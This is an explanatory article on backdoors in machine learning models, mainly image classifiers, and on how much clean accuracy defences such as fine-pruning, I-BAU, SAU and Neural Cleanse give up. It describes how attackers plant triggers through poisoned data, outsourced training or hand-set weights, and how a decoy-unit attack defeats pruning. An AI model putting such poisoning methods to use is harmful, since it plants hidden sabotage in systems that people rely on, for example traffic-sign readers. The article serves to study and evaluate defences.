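# Backdoor defences and lost accuracy: how the cost of failure sets the balance

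## Backdoors, defences and how both are scored

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine learning model during training, or later by editing the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output). The behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a sticker, a faint pattern or another feature the attacker chooses. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list.

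The first backdoor attacks date to 2017 and the first defences to 2018, according to *SoK*, a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025). The review analyses 183 defence papers published since then. Many of these defences alter the model, which often makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Whether that loss is tolerable depends a good deal on what the model is for.

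The founding example of a backdoor is the traffic-sign classifier in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers started with 8,612 images of US stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They pasted a yellow square, roughly the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of stop-sign images, changed the labels of those copies to "speed limit", and trained a standard detection network on the original and altered images. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

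*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) defines a backdoor as a hidden pattern that produces unexpected behaviour if and only if a specific trigger is present. The same trigger works on arbitrary images because someone has changed the model. An adversarial example, by contrast, is an alteration computed for one particular image to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. In the BadNets experiments, the yellow square did limited damage to an honestly trained network, which correctly read 81.3% of the stop signs with the square and 87.8% without it.

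### How an attacker plants a backdoor

An attacker needs only some influence over the training data to plant a backdoor. Developers often collect images from public sources, where an attacker can add altered ones without interfering with the rest of the training process. The share of altered images, called the poisoning rate, can be small. Rates of 1% and 5% were the most common in the defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed. Some attacks leave the labels correct, which makes the altered images harder to spot by eye. Abad and colleagues also describe an attacker who has no access to the developer's systems and puts stickers on real stop signs, hoping that someone will photograph them for a training set.

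Outsourced training gives the attacker far more control. A company that lacks the computing power to train a network sends its data and network design to a provider, which returns the weights. A malicious provider can poison the data, change the training settings, or set the weights by hand.

Developers also download finished models from public repositories and retrain them for their own tasks. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used third-party weights. Retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US traffic sign classifier on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user would. The retrained classifier's accuracy fell from 74.9% on clean signs to 61.6% on signs with the trigger. For a network without the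 backdoor, retrained the same way, accuracy fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

Later attacks use more elaborate triggers than a yellow square. The Blended attack lays a faint second image over the whole picture, WaNet warps the picture slightly, and Input-Aware generates a different trigger for each image. Researchers use these attacks and BadNets as standard tests of a defence, and a defence that stops one may fail against another.

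### Why ordinary testing misses it

A buyer who distrusts a supplier will normally hold back some labelled images, run the model on them, and accept it if its accuracy reaches a target. Gu and colleagues designed their attack to pass this check. The held-back images contain no yellow squares, so the backdoor never activates, and the attacker only has to keep accuracy on ordinary signs above the target. Their tampered sign classifier averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained one.

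The tampering lowered accuracy on speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 82.9% and raised accuracy on warning signs from 91.0% to 93.3%. A buyer could see that shift only by comparing the model with an untampered version, and a buyer who had that version would not need the supplier. In the Swedish case, the comparison would have been misleading because the tampered model was more accurate on clean signs.

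Looking for the trigger directly is not much easier. The trigger can take any shape and sit anywhere in the image, and Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can test a neural network on every possible input.

### Families of defence

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark with 20 attacks and 32 defences, sorts defences by the stage at which they act. The stage largely determines what the defender must have.

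**Cleaning the data** means searching the training set for poisoned examples and discarding them before training. Spectral signature methods, which the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) summarises, look for training images whose internal representation in a network points in an unusual direction. The defender needs access to the training set, so this doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model.

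Some defences change the training procedure to keep the model from learning a backdoor from data that may be poisoned. The defender needs control of the whole training run. Many of these procedures alternate between picking out suspicious examples and updating the weights. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes Anti-Backdoor Learning as aiming to train a clean model directly on poisoned data.

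**Repairing a finished model.** Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their sign classifier that fired only when the trigger was present, which suggests removing such neurons. Fine-Pruning, a method from 2018, does roughly that. It keeps removing the filters (small pattern detectors inside the network) that respond least to clean images until accuracy on a validation set drops below a limit the defender has chosen. It then retrains the rest of the network on clean images. Other repairs only adjust the weights. All of these methods need access to the weights, and nearly all need some trusted clean data.

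Neural Cleanse scans a model for a backdoor by computing, for each class, the smallest patch that would push images of every other class into it. If the network has a backdoor leading to class *t*, the patch for *t* can be no larger than the attacker's trigger, and it should be much smaller than the patch for any untouched class. An abnormally small patch therefore reveals both the backdoor and its target, and the defender can use the reconstructed trigger to repair the model. Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has the model, a set of correctly labelled samples and substantial computing power. The computation grows with the number of classes, which is why Dunnett and colleagues ran the method only on their ten-class dataset.

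Some defences leave the model unchanged and filter each input as it arrives. STRIP repeatedly applies strong disturbances to the input and checks whether the prediction changes. The prediction for an ordinary image of a stop sign soon changes, whereas a trigger tends to force the same prediction each time. The filter has to keep pace with the model, which matters in a moving car.

Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed act after training, and the trade-off between accuracy and security is most visible in those that repair a model. Fine-Pruning's stopping rule requires the defender to state in advance how much accuracy to give up. Wang and colleagues argue that many users cannot avoid this loss by discarding a suspect model and training a replacement, because they have only the infected model and some validation images, not the original training data.

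Almost all work in this field relies on the trusted clean set. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, gave each repair method a clean subset equal to 5% of the training data. That is about 1,960 images for the commonly used German traffic-sign dataset, which has 39,209 training images in 43 classes. Dunnett and colleagues tried 2, 10 and 100 images per class, or between 86 and 4,300 for the same 43 classes, and found that repairs based on retraining lost more ordinary accuracy as the set shrank. Abad and colleagues call a clean held-out set a standard assumption in the literature. They are more critical of defences that require clean samples from the original training data, which someone who downloads a model from a public repository will rarely have. Fresh images of the same kind are a more realistic requirement.

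### Three scores

Researchers describe the outcome of a defence with three numbers, though the names vary from paper to paper.

- **Clean accuracy** is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model handles correctly.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Dunnett and colleagues leave out inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class, since a speed-limit sign read as a speed limit proves nothing.
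- **Recovery accuracy** is the share of triggered inputs that the model handles correctly after a defence. Wu and colleagues call it robust accuracy.

A model cannot classify the same triggered stop sign as both a speed limit sign and a stop sign, so attack success and recovery accuracy add up to at most 100%. They often add up to less, because the model can also give an answer that neither the attacker nor the owner wanted.

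To see the difference, suppose a sign classifier has the yellow-square backdoor and a tester has 100 clean images: 50 stop signs, 25 speed limit signs and 25 warning signs. The tester also makes a copy of each stop sign image with a yellow square added, then runs both sets through the model before and after a repair.

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images read correctly, of 100 | 95 | 92 |
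| **Clean accuracy** | **95%** | **92%** |
| Triggered stop signs read as speed limit, of 50 | 46 | 0 |
| **Attack success rate** | **92%** | **0%** |
| Triggered stop signs read as stop, of 50 | 3 | 30 |
| **Recovery accuracy** | **6%** | **60%** |
| Triggered stop signs read as warning, of 50 | 1 | 20 |

The repair lowers attack success from 92% to zero, a complete success by the usual measure, and reduces accuracy by 3 percentage points. However, the model still misclassifies 20 of the 50 triggered stop signs. These errors don't count as attack successes because the model now labels the signs as warning signs instead of the speed limit signs the attacker wanted. A car that takes a stop sign for a warning sign may still drive into the junction.

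Published evaluations have mostly ignored recovery. Among the repair methods that Dunnett and colleagues surveyed, only SAU's developers had measured it. When Dunnett and colleagues did so across many settings, recovery varied widely even for the best methods. Wu and colleagues found that the shortfall tends to grow with the number of classes, which makes sense because there are more possible wrong answers. Full recovery may be unrealistic, though, since even the sign classifier without a backdoor in the BadNets experiments lost 6.5 points on stop signs when the square was present.

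Because clean accuracy is an average, it can hide a large loss in one class. Suppose all three additional errors in the invented test are on stop signs, so the model classifies 45 of the 50 clean ones correctly instead of 48. Accuracy on stop signs then drops by 6 points, twice the overall loss. The change in clean accuracy is the sum of the changes in each class, weighted by that class's share of the test images, so a loss in a rare class has little effect on the total, and gains in other classes can cancel it. On the German signs, Song and colleagues found that a repair called I-BAU raised overall clean accuracy by 0.69 points but lowered accuracy in the worst-hit class by 25.19 points.

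Only a researcher who planted the backdoor can fill in the whole table. A developer with a suspect model has no triggered images and so, as Dunnett and colleagues stress, cannot observe attack success or recovery after a repair. The developer can measure how much ordinary accuracy the repair lost, but must rely on published tests to judge its benefit. Those tests may overstate the benefit, since Song and colleagues cite two studies in which backdoors that seemed to be gone after a repair could be brought back.

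### Putting a price on the exchange

With several scores per defence, researchers need some way to rank the results, and every way of ranking implies a rate of exchange between them. One of the summary scores in BackdoorBench is the defence effectiveness rate:

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

The falls in attack success and clean accuracy are both fractions, and a negative fall counts as zero. The invented repair scores (0.92 − 0.03 + 1) / 2 = 0.945. The formula gives equal weight to a point of clean accuracy and a point of attack success. A repair that lowers attack success by 92 points and accuracy by 30 points therefore scores 0.81, the same as one that lowers attack success by 62 points and leaves accuracy unchanged.

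Song and colleagues use another common approach to select the repaired models they study. From the versions with an attack success rate of 10% or less, they pick the one that is most accurate on clean images. A version with a 9% attack success rate is therefore chosen over one with a rate of zero if it is even slightly more accurate.

Both rules are reasonable for comparing methods in a laboratory, where the aim is to treat all methods alike, but neither accounts for the consequences of a model's errors. The maker of a self-driving car and the maker of a photo app could test the same two repairs, get the same scores, and have good reason to choose differently, because they may accept different losses of clean accuracy for the same fall in attack success.

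## Why removing a backdoor lowers accuracy, and by how much

A defender who repairs a suspect model has its weights and some clean images, but no example of the trigger. Every repair therefore relies on a guess about what distinguishes a backdoor from ordinary behaviour, and damages any ordinary behaviour that fits the guess. Accuracy falls further when the defender has few clean images, because a model retrained on a few hundred images can fit them closely and become less accurate on everything else.

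### Fine-pruning: removing the units that stay quiet

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reason that a network can learn a backdoor only if it has spare capacity, so they assume the backdoor sits in parts of the network that the ordinary task does not use. Their method ranks the units in the last convolutional layer by average activation (output strength) on clean inputs. It removes them one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy falls below the preset limit, and then retrains the remaining network.

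They tried this on three backdoored networks. A face recogniser identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A spoken-digit recogniser output the next digit up whenever the audio contained a certain noise pattern. A traffic-sign detector misidentified the type of any sign with a Post-it note on it.

Pruning went through roughly the same phases in all three. Removing the first units affected neither accuracy nor attack success, because those units were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs. Further pruning lowered attack success while accuracy held steady. Finally, pruning removed units that were necessary for processing clean inputs, and accuracy began to drop.

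The accuracy limit determines how much the method prunes. Ideally, pruning would stop just before accuracy starts to fall, but a defender without triggered inputs can't tell when the backdoor has gone. The defender has to watch for a drop in accuracy instead, so pruning stops only after some accuracy is lost. With the limit at 4%, pruning alone cut attack success from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs. Attack success fell sharply only after the researchers had removed between 68% and 82% of the units in the layer.

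Pruning lowers accuracy much more when clean and triggered inputs use the same units. Liu and colleagues built an attack that forces this overlap. They trained a clean network, pruned its idle units, and trained the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the remaining units had to store both the clean and the backdoor behaviour. They then put the pruned units back as decoys. A defender who prunes this network removes the decoys first, and then units that both behaviours need. In speech recognition, reducing attack success to 13% lowered accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. In face recognition, clean accuracy had already fallen below 23% when the backdoor stopped working.

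Some sharing probably occurs even if the attacker makes no such effort. Dunnett and colleagues discuss measurements from a later pruning method, CLP, that compare each filter's response to the same image with and without the trigger. Most filters reacted to the trigger at least a little, and the filters didn't form two distinct groups, so any cut-off between "backdoor" and "clean" filters will remove some useful ones or leave some harmful ones.

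Retraining after pruning deals with part of this problem. Retraining on clean data alone reduced the success rate of the ordinary attack on traffic signs only from 99.1% to 92.1%. Training adjusts only the units that its inputs activate, and clean images did not activate the backdoor units. Pruning removes those inactive units. Retraining then recovers lost accuracy and overwrites backdoor behaviour in the units that clean and backdoored inputs both activate.

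The combination lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points in these experiments. It cut attack success to 2% or less on faces and speech, even against the attack with decoys. The sign detector's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.3%, but attack success was still 28.8%. For this detector, attack success meant the relative fall in accuracy when the trigger was present, so the repaired model classified only about 62% of the triggered signs correctly.

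In these results, removing a backdoor seemed to lower accuracy very little. Later tests with other attacks and smaller amounts of clean data were much less favourable, and one of them was reported alongside the next repair method.

### I-BAU: training against the worst pattern

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, do not assume that a backdoor has units of its own. Their method, I-BAU, treats a backdoor as a single change to the input that makes the model fail on many images at once. It searches for the most damaging change of this kind and trains the model to withstand it:

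θ* = arg min_θ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ C} (1/n) Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Here θ is the model's weights, xᵢ and yᵢ are the *n* clean images and their correct labels, δ is a pattern added to every image, and C limits its size. The loss L grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct label. The maximum is the loss under the most harmful pattern, and minimising over θ gives the weights that make this loss as small as possible.

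The formula resembles the one used in adversarial training, a standard defence against adversarial examples. Adversarial training computes a separate δ for each image, whereas I-BAU computes a single δ that works on all of them, as a trigger does. I-BAU's δ raises the loss on the correct label without steering towards any particular wrong class, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose.

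Each round starts with a blank pattern, strengthens it over several steps, and then updates the weights. Simply alternating between the two tasks gave erratic results over 20 trial runs. One difficulty is that a change in the weights also changes which pattern is most damaging. I-BAU accounts for this in its update. Writing H(δ, θ) for the average loss in the formula above, the direction of the update is

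∇ψ(θ) = ∇_θ H(δ, θ) + (∇δ(θ))ᵀ ∇_δ H(δ, θ)

The first term measures how the weights affect the loss while the pattern stays fixed. The second term adds the weights' indirect effect on the loss through changes in the pattern. Calculating exactly how the pattern responds to the weights is impractical for a large network, so the method approximates it.

Raising the size limit C or the number of rounds should make I-BAU more aggressive. Zeng and colleagues report that C had no discernible effect, although a larger C should lower accuracy because the model must learn to ignore bigger changes. The number of rounds matters more. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, accuracy tended to fall as the repair went on. To compare I-BAU with other defences, the researchers therefore took its results at the point where its accuracy had dropped to about the level of the most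 effective rival, so the loss they report depends partly on where they chose to stop.

At that point, I-BAU had lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.5 points against seven attacks that each targeted one class, and had cut attack success from nearly 100% to between 3% and 18%. Accuracy fell further when there was more hidden behaviour to remove. It fell by 6.0 points for an attack that shifted every class to the next one. For a model with seven triggers for seven different classes, it fell by 8.5 points, from 86.0% to 77.4%, and average attack success was still 13%.

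After 100 rounds, the same method had raised accuracy on the German traffic signs in all eight single-trigger tests, for example from 97.7% to 99.4% against BadNets. Zeng and colleagues had 5,000 clean images for the repair, and the model could evidently still learn from them. Sign recognition is also easier than CIFAR-10 for these networks, so accuracy need not fall when the task is easy and clean data is plentiful.

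A poorly chosen setting can still ruin a model's accuracy on easy data. Another repair, NAD, retrains a model to match the internal activation patterns of a fine-tuned copy. On the German signs, it cut accuracy from 97.7% to 15.2% in the BadNets test. Zeng and colleagues attribute NAD's poor results on signs to its default image preparation, which flips pictures at random. A photograph of a frog still shows a frog when flipped, but a "turn left" sign then points right.

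The tests with smaller clean sets show the effect of overfitting most clearly. The model in the following table, whose trigger was a faint watermark, began with 84.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an attack success rate of almost 100%.

| Clean images available | I-BAU: accuracy | I-BAU: attack success | Fine-pruning: accuracy | Fine-pruning: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 83.6% | 3.4% | 81.6% | 99.9% |
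| 2,500 | 82.2% | 7.0% | 81.4% | 99.6% |
| 500 | 80.1% | 5.2% | 78.1% | 85.7% |
| 100 | 76.9% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 97.8% |

I-BAU removed most of the backdoor with each of these sets, but its accuracy loss grew from 1.3 points with 5,000 images to 8.0 points with 100. Fine-pruning lost 11.9 points with 100 images and left the backdoor almost intact, so a large accuracy loss is not evidence that a repair has worked.

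Zeng and colleagues also derive a bound that helps explain why small clean sets are a problem. For a linear classifier, they bound the error on new images carrying the pattern by the error measured on the clean set with the pattern added, plus two terms that shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of clean images. These terms are five times as large with 100 images as with 2,500. Their bound for neural networks is more complicated, but it also tightens as the clean set grows.

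### FT-SAM and SAU: pushing the model further from its starting point

Ordinary retraining often leaves a backdoor in place because it barely moves the weights. The developers of FT-SAM, a repair from 2023, suggest that the model sits in a narrow valley of the loss, where it does well on clean images and still responds to the trigger. Retraining on clean images gives it little reason to leave. FT-SAM pushes it out by demanding good performance even after someone disturbs the weights. Dunnett and colleagues give the objective as

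min_θ max_{‖T⁻¹ξ‖₂ ≤ ε} L(D, θ + ξ)

where D is the clean set, ξ is a disturbance added to the weights, and T is a matrix holding the absolute size of each weight. At each step, the method finds the disturbance that hurts most and then adjusts the weights to reduce the harm. The matrix T allows larger disturbances to larger weights. FT-SAM's developers had found that the size of the weights goes together with sensitivity to the trigger, so the method pushes hardest where they expect the backdoor to be.

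The setting ε controls how aggressive the repair is. A larger value forces the model to perform well over a wider region around its current weights, which moves it further from its starting weights. Those weights held the backdoor, but also what the model had learned from the full training set. Dunnett and colleagues point out that ε limits the disturbance at each step but not how far the weights move over many steps. The method also estimates the disturbance from the small clean set, so the weights may drift towards values that suit those few images.

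SAU, also from 2023, again changes the input. It searches for a separate disturbance for each clean image, favouring those that make the model under repair and a frozen copy of the original give the same wrong answer. SAU's developers found that real triggers tend to fool both models in the same way, whereas ordinary adversarial examples often don't. SAU then trains the model to stay accurate on the clean images and to lower its confidence in the wrong answers the disturbances produced.

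A defender can make SAU more aggressive by allowing larger disturbances or giving less weight to accuracy on clean images. SAU's filter is meant to preserve useful behaviour, since the model doesn't have to unlearn every sensitivity that an adversarial example could exploit, but it is imperfect because the defender never sees the real trigger. The penalty also pushes the model away from a wrong class without indicating the right one, which may be one reason SAU is better at lowering attack success than at restoring correct answers.

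### The 2024 benchmark: more removal, more loss

Developers usually test their own repair methods in a few settings they chose, so independent comparisons are a better guide to how much accuracy a repair loses. Dunnett and colleagues tested 16 methods on 288 combinations of attack, dataset, network design and poisoning rate. They repeated each test with clean sets of three sizes, drawn at random ten times, and ran 122,236 experiments in total.

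They measure accuracy loss relative to the starting level, so a fall from 60% to 57% counts as a 5% reduction, and a fall from 95% to 92% as about 3%. This makes datasets of different difficulty easier to compare, but it makes the same 3-point drop look smaller on a model that started with higher accuracy. In the second example, the share of wrong answers rises from 5% to 8%.

None of the newer pruning methods improved on fine-pruning's median results for attack success, accuracy and recovery together. ANP, BNP, CLP and NPD came close. Others kept accuracy high but left the backdoor working. Even the better methods, which had low median attack success, had a long tail of failures, so the median is a poor guide to what will happen to a particular model.

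FT-SAM and SAU reduced attack success further than plain retraining, and with less variation between settings, but both had a higher median accuracy loss. Across network designs, FT-SAM's worst failures to remove the backdoor tended to be larger where its worst accuracy losses were smaller. Recovery remained poor for both methods.

I-BAU did worse than plain retraining on all three measures, although Zeng and colleagues had found it at least as good as competing defences in most of their tests. Zeng and colleagues used one network design and usually had 5,000 clean images. Dunnett and colleagues used four designs, three of them for I-BAU, and had only 2 to 100 images per class, or 20 to 1,000 images in total on CIFAR-10. They suspect that I-BAU's complicated update makes it prone to overfitting when data is this scarce.

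Among retraining methods, SAU was affected less than most by a shortage of clean data. Pruning methods were steadier, probably because deleting units gives them fewer ways to overfit a handful of images. A defender with very little clean data may therefore have to choose between pruning, which loses a predictable amount of accuracy but removes the backdoor less reliably, and retraining, which removes more of the backdoor but loses more accuracy.

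### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

The datasets in the 2024 benchmark had at most 200 classes. In 2025, Abad and colleagues tested about 15 defences in more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). The trade-off between accuracy and security became much worse as the data became harder.

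On MNIST, the best defences reduce accuracy only slightly. PDB, a 2024 method that plants a protective backdoor during training, kept accuracy near 99% and attack success below 10%. The following table gives results for five defences on the harder datasets, averaged over attacks and network designs, when the attacker had poisoned 1% of the training images.

| Defence | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: attack success | ImageNet-1K: accuracy | ImageNet-1K: attack success |
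|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 40.2% | 24.6% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| NAD | 64.5% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.2% | 18.1% | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| BadExpert | 82.1% | 73.9% | 76.8% | 57.3% |
| Metasift | 12.3% | 22.7% | 70.8% | 0.2% |

Without a defence, the attacked models averaged about 75% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 71% on ImageNet. The comparison is approximate because some runs failed and are missing from the averages. That is probably why BadExpert, which tries to detect triggered inputs, appears more accurate than an undefended model.

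An accuracy of 0.1% on 1,000 classes is no better than random guessing, so NAD had destroyed the model. Its 50% attack success probably reflects networks that assigned every image to the same class. I-BAU's low attack success on ImageNet doesn't show that the defence worked, because a model that classifies almost nothing correctly will rarely output the attacker's class either.

Metasift is an exception to the trend because it kept ImageNet models accurate and almost free of backdoors but wrecked those trained on CIFAR-100. These results suggest that the number of classes is only part of the explanation. Metasift picks out a clean subset of the training data before training begins, so a defender who has only a finished model can't use it.

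Tuning probably explains another part of the lost accuracy. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, which its developers had often chosen on small datasets, and they acknowledge that this probably understates what several defences can do. A near-total collapse in accuracy on ImageNet is therefore poor evidence of how little accuracy a method could lose while removing a backdoor there. It does show what may happen when a developer runs the published code unchanged, though the developer could at least see the collapse in an ordinary accuracy test.

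The kind of trigger also affected how much accuracy was lost. On CIFAR-100, PDB and NAD cut attack success to 1% or less for the simpler triggers while keeping accuracy between 60% and 70%. Narcissus, a subtle attack that leaves the training labels correct, was much harder to remove. The defences that suppressed it best reduced accuracy to single digits, while Trap and Replace kept accuracy at about 53% but left attack success at about 22%.

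Newer methods have not clearly solved the problem. PDB did well on MNIST but did not finish within ten hours on ImageNet. AIBD, published in 2025, reduced attack success on CIFAR-100 to 0.1% in the 1% poisoning test, but accuracy fell to 2.9%. BadExpert, from 2024, preserved accuracy but left most attacks working. Default settings may also explain some of these failures, but Abad and colleagues found no method that combined high accuracy with low attack success on all three datasets.

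They also repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was stable across runs for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half. In that test, the accuracy lost to a defence was easier to predict than the reduction in attack success.

Published papers are a poor guide to the size of the loss because many leave it out. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers and found that about 48% of those at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences reported clean accuracy, while about 65% and 80% reported attack success. Some of these omissions are reasonable, since a method that only detects backdoors doesn't change the model. But over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet, so the published losses come mostly from data on which removing a backdoor lowers accuracy only slightly.

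### How much loss researchers tolerate

Researchers need a limit on accuracy loss to decide whether a defence has succeeded, and have chosen very different ones. Liu and colleagues stopped pruning at a 4% loss. Zeng and colleagues marked any defence that lost more than 10 points as a failure. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) used a cut-off of 2 points when testing defences against their own attack.

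In *Fine-mixing*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) blended the weights of a suspect language model with those of a clean pre-trained one and then retrained the result. They set the limit on lost accuracy at 2 to 3 points for easier text-classification tasks and about 10 points for harder ones. Varying the limit makes sense for comparing methods, since a strict limit on a hard task might rule out every defence.

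However, mistakes on harder tasks don't always do more harm. Liu and colleagues applied the same 4% limit to traffic signs, faces and spoken digits. Zeng and colleagues applied their 10-point limit to traffic signs and to CIFAR-10's small photographs of animals and vehicles.

The same limit on lost accuracy can also allow very different increases in errors. A 10-point loss on a CIFAR-10 model with 85% accuracy raises the error rate from 15% to 25%, or by two thirds. On a sign classifier with 97.7% accuracy, the same loss raises the error rate from 2.3% to 12.3%, more than five times as many errors. If anything, the easier task needs the tighter limit. Fine-mixing's rule does set tighter limits for easier tasks, but only because small losses are achievable on them.

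Liu and colleagues also compared defences by subtracting attack success from clean accuracy. On the ordinary speech attack, fine-pruning scored 0.968 and retraining alone scored 0.555. Like the defence effectiveness rate in BackdoorBench, this subtraction gives accuracy and attack success equal weight, whatever the digit recogniser is used for.

### What theory can guarantee

All the repairs above rest on experiments, and a new attack can defeat them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor with a mathematical guarantee, even if no practical test can detect it. The guarantee depends on the relationship between inputs and correct labels, which the attacker can't change, and not on how the attacker built the model.

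In a simplified case, each input is a string of bits and the correct label follows a linear rule f, so that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), where 1 + 1 = 0. A defender who wants the label of a suspicious input x picks a random string r and runs the model on x + r and r. The two answers add up to f(x) because r + r = 0. The model never receives x itself, and each string it receives is completely random on its own, so a trigger in x has no special effect.

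If the model is wrong on a share e of random inputs, the probability that either of the two answers is wrong is at most 2e. With an error rate of 5%, the defender therefore gets the right label at least 90% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random strings and taking a majority vote makes a mistake very unlikely on both triggered and ordinary inputs.

The defence loses accuracy because it assumes the labels follow a linear rule. If that rule gives the wrong label for a share d of inputs, the model disagrees with it on at most a share e + d of random inputs. As long as 2(e + d) is below one half, enough repetitions will recover the rule's answer almost every time. The repaired system is then wrong on a share of about d of ordinary inputs, however the attacker designed the backdoor. If the rule fails on 3% of inputs, the defence can lower accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points,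 plus a small allowance for errors in the vote.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove results of this type for broader families of rules. One technique removes all backdoors from a model when the correct labels are close to a function built from a limited number of strong wave-like components. Others need less computation and protect individual inputs when the labels are close to a linear or polynomial function. All of these techniques query the model and don't need access to its weights.

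The assumptions are hard to meet, because the defender must know that the correct labels are close to a function of the right family, and the inputs must follow a suitable distribution. Street photographs are not known to meet either condition. For example, adding random noise to a picture of a stop sign does not produce another picture whose label reveals anything about the first. Developers of image classifiers therefore still have to measure how much accuracy they lose by removing a backdoor.

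## What a defence costs a model that has no backdoor

The accuracy losses that researchers publish nearly always come from models they backdoored themselves. A developer who downloads a model doesn't know whether it has a backdoor. If backdoors are rare, most of the models that developers apply a defence to will be clean, so the loss they usually incur is the accuracy the defence takes from a clean model.

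Abad and colleagues found that most of the defence papers they reviewed do not discuss how the defence affects a model that has no backdoor, although the share that do has grown over the years. They recommend that every paper report the clean accuracy for this case.

### The never-poisoned twin

In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) propose using a control to measure how much accuracy a defence takes from a model that has no backdoor. They train a backdoored model, then a twin with the same network design, settings, data order and random seed, but with the original images in place of the poisoned ones. They apply the same defence to both models. Any accuracy the twin loses can't be due to removing a backdoor. They call this loss the tare, after the container's weight, which a shopkeeper subtracts when weighing goods.

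They ran these tests in BackdoorBench, which requires some poisoned images in every run, so they trained most of their twins on data with ten such images out of 50,000. They accepted a twin only if its attack success rate was below 5%. When they checked with twins trained on no poisoned images, the measured accuracy loss changed by at most 0.35 points.

Write A(M) for the clean accuracy of a model M, P for the backdoored model, T for the twin, and D(M) for a model after the defence. Then

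reported cost = A(P) − A(D(P))

cost on a clean model = A(T) − A(D(T))

reported cost = cost on a clean model + interaction

The interaction is the backdoored model's accuracy loss minus that of its clean twin. The table below gives averages over eleven pairs of models (eight for Neural Cleanse) on CIFAR-10, with a BadNets trigger on 10% of the backdoored models' training images.

| Defence | Reported cost (points) | Cost on a clean model | Interaction |
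|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (retraining alone) | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| ANP (a pruning method) | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |

The reported loss of accuracy is a poor guide to the loss on a clean model. Fine-pruning appears to raise accuracy slightly, but it lowers a clean model's accuracy by about a point. SAU lowers a clean model's accuracy by almost twice as much as the usual test shows. An eighth defence, Anti-Backdoor Learning, wrecked most of the clean twins and lowered their accuracy by 33 points on average.

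A clean model can lose more accuracy to a defence than a backdoored one. I-BAU lowered the clean twins' accuracy from 93.7% to about 88.0%, and the backdoored models' from about 91.7% to 87.8%. The backdoored models lost less because they ended at nearly the same accuracy as the twins, but poisoning had already lowered their starting accuracy by about 2 points.

Across the seven defences in the table, the average reported loss of accuracy was 2.34 points, and the average loss on a clean model was 1.98. The 0.36-point difference can't be taken as the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor, because the repaired clean twins finished 2.42 points ahead of the repaired backdoored models, and the experiment can't show how much of that gap comes from the removal and how much from the earlier poisoning. Xu and colleagues therefore report both figures without claiming that either is the loss from removal.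 The ambiguity doesn't matter to a developer with a clean model, for whom the twin's loss is the relevant number.

Some of these accuracy losses depend on information that a developer won't have. ANP needs a threshold for how much to prune, and the figure of 2.49 points comes from choosing that threshold based on attack success on triggered test images. When Xu and colleagues used a rule that needs no triggered images, ANP's accuracy loss on a clean model rose to 6.44 points.

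The loss in accuracy also depends on how much clean data the defender has. In a separate set of runs, fine-pruning lowered a clean model's accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the training data and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it.

A small loss of accuracy on a clean model may also mean that the defence does very little to remove backdoors. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed the BadNets backdoor every time in the table's experiment, but they brought attack success down to 5% or less in only 1 of 69 repairs against four other attacks.

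All the measurements use two families of network, ResNet and VGG, and the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The paper is an October 2026 preprint, so outside reviewers may not have checked it yet. But Xu and colleagues wrote down many of their predictions before running the experiments, and they list the ones that failed.

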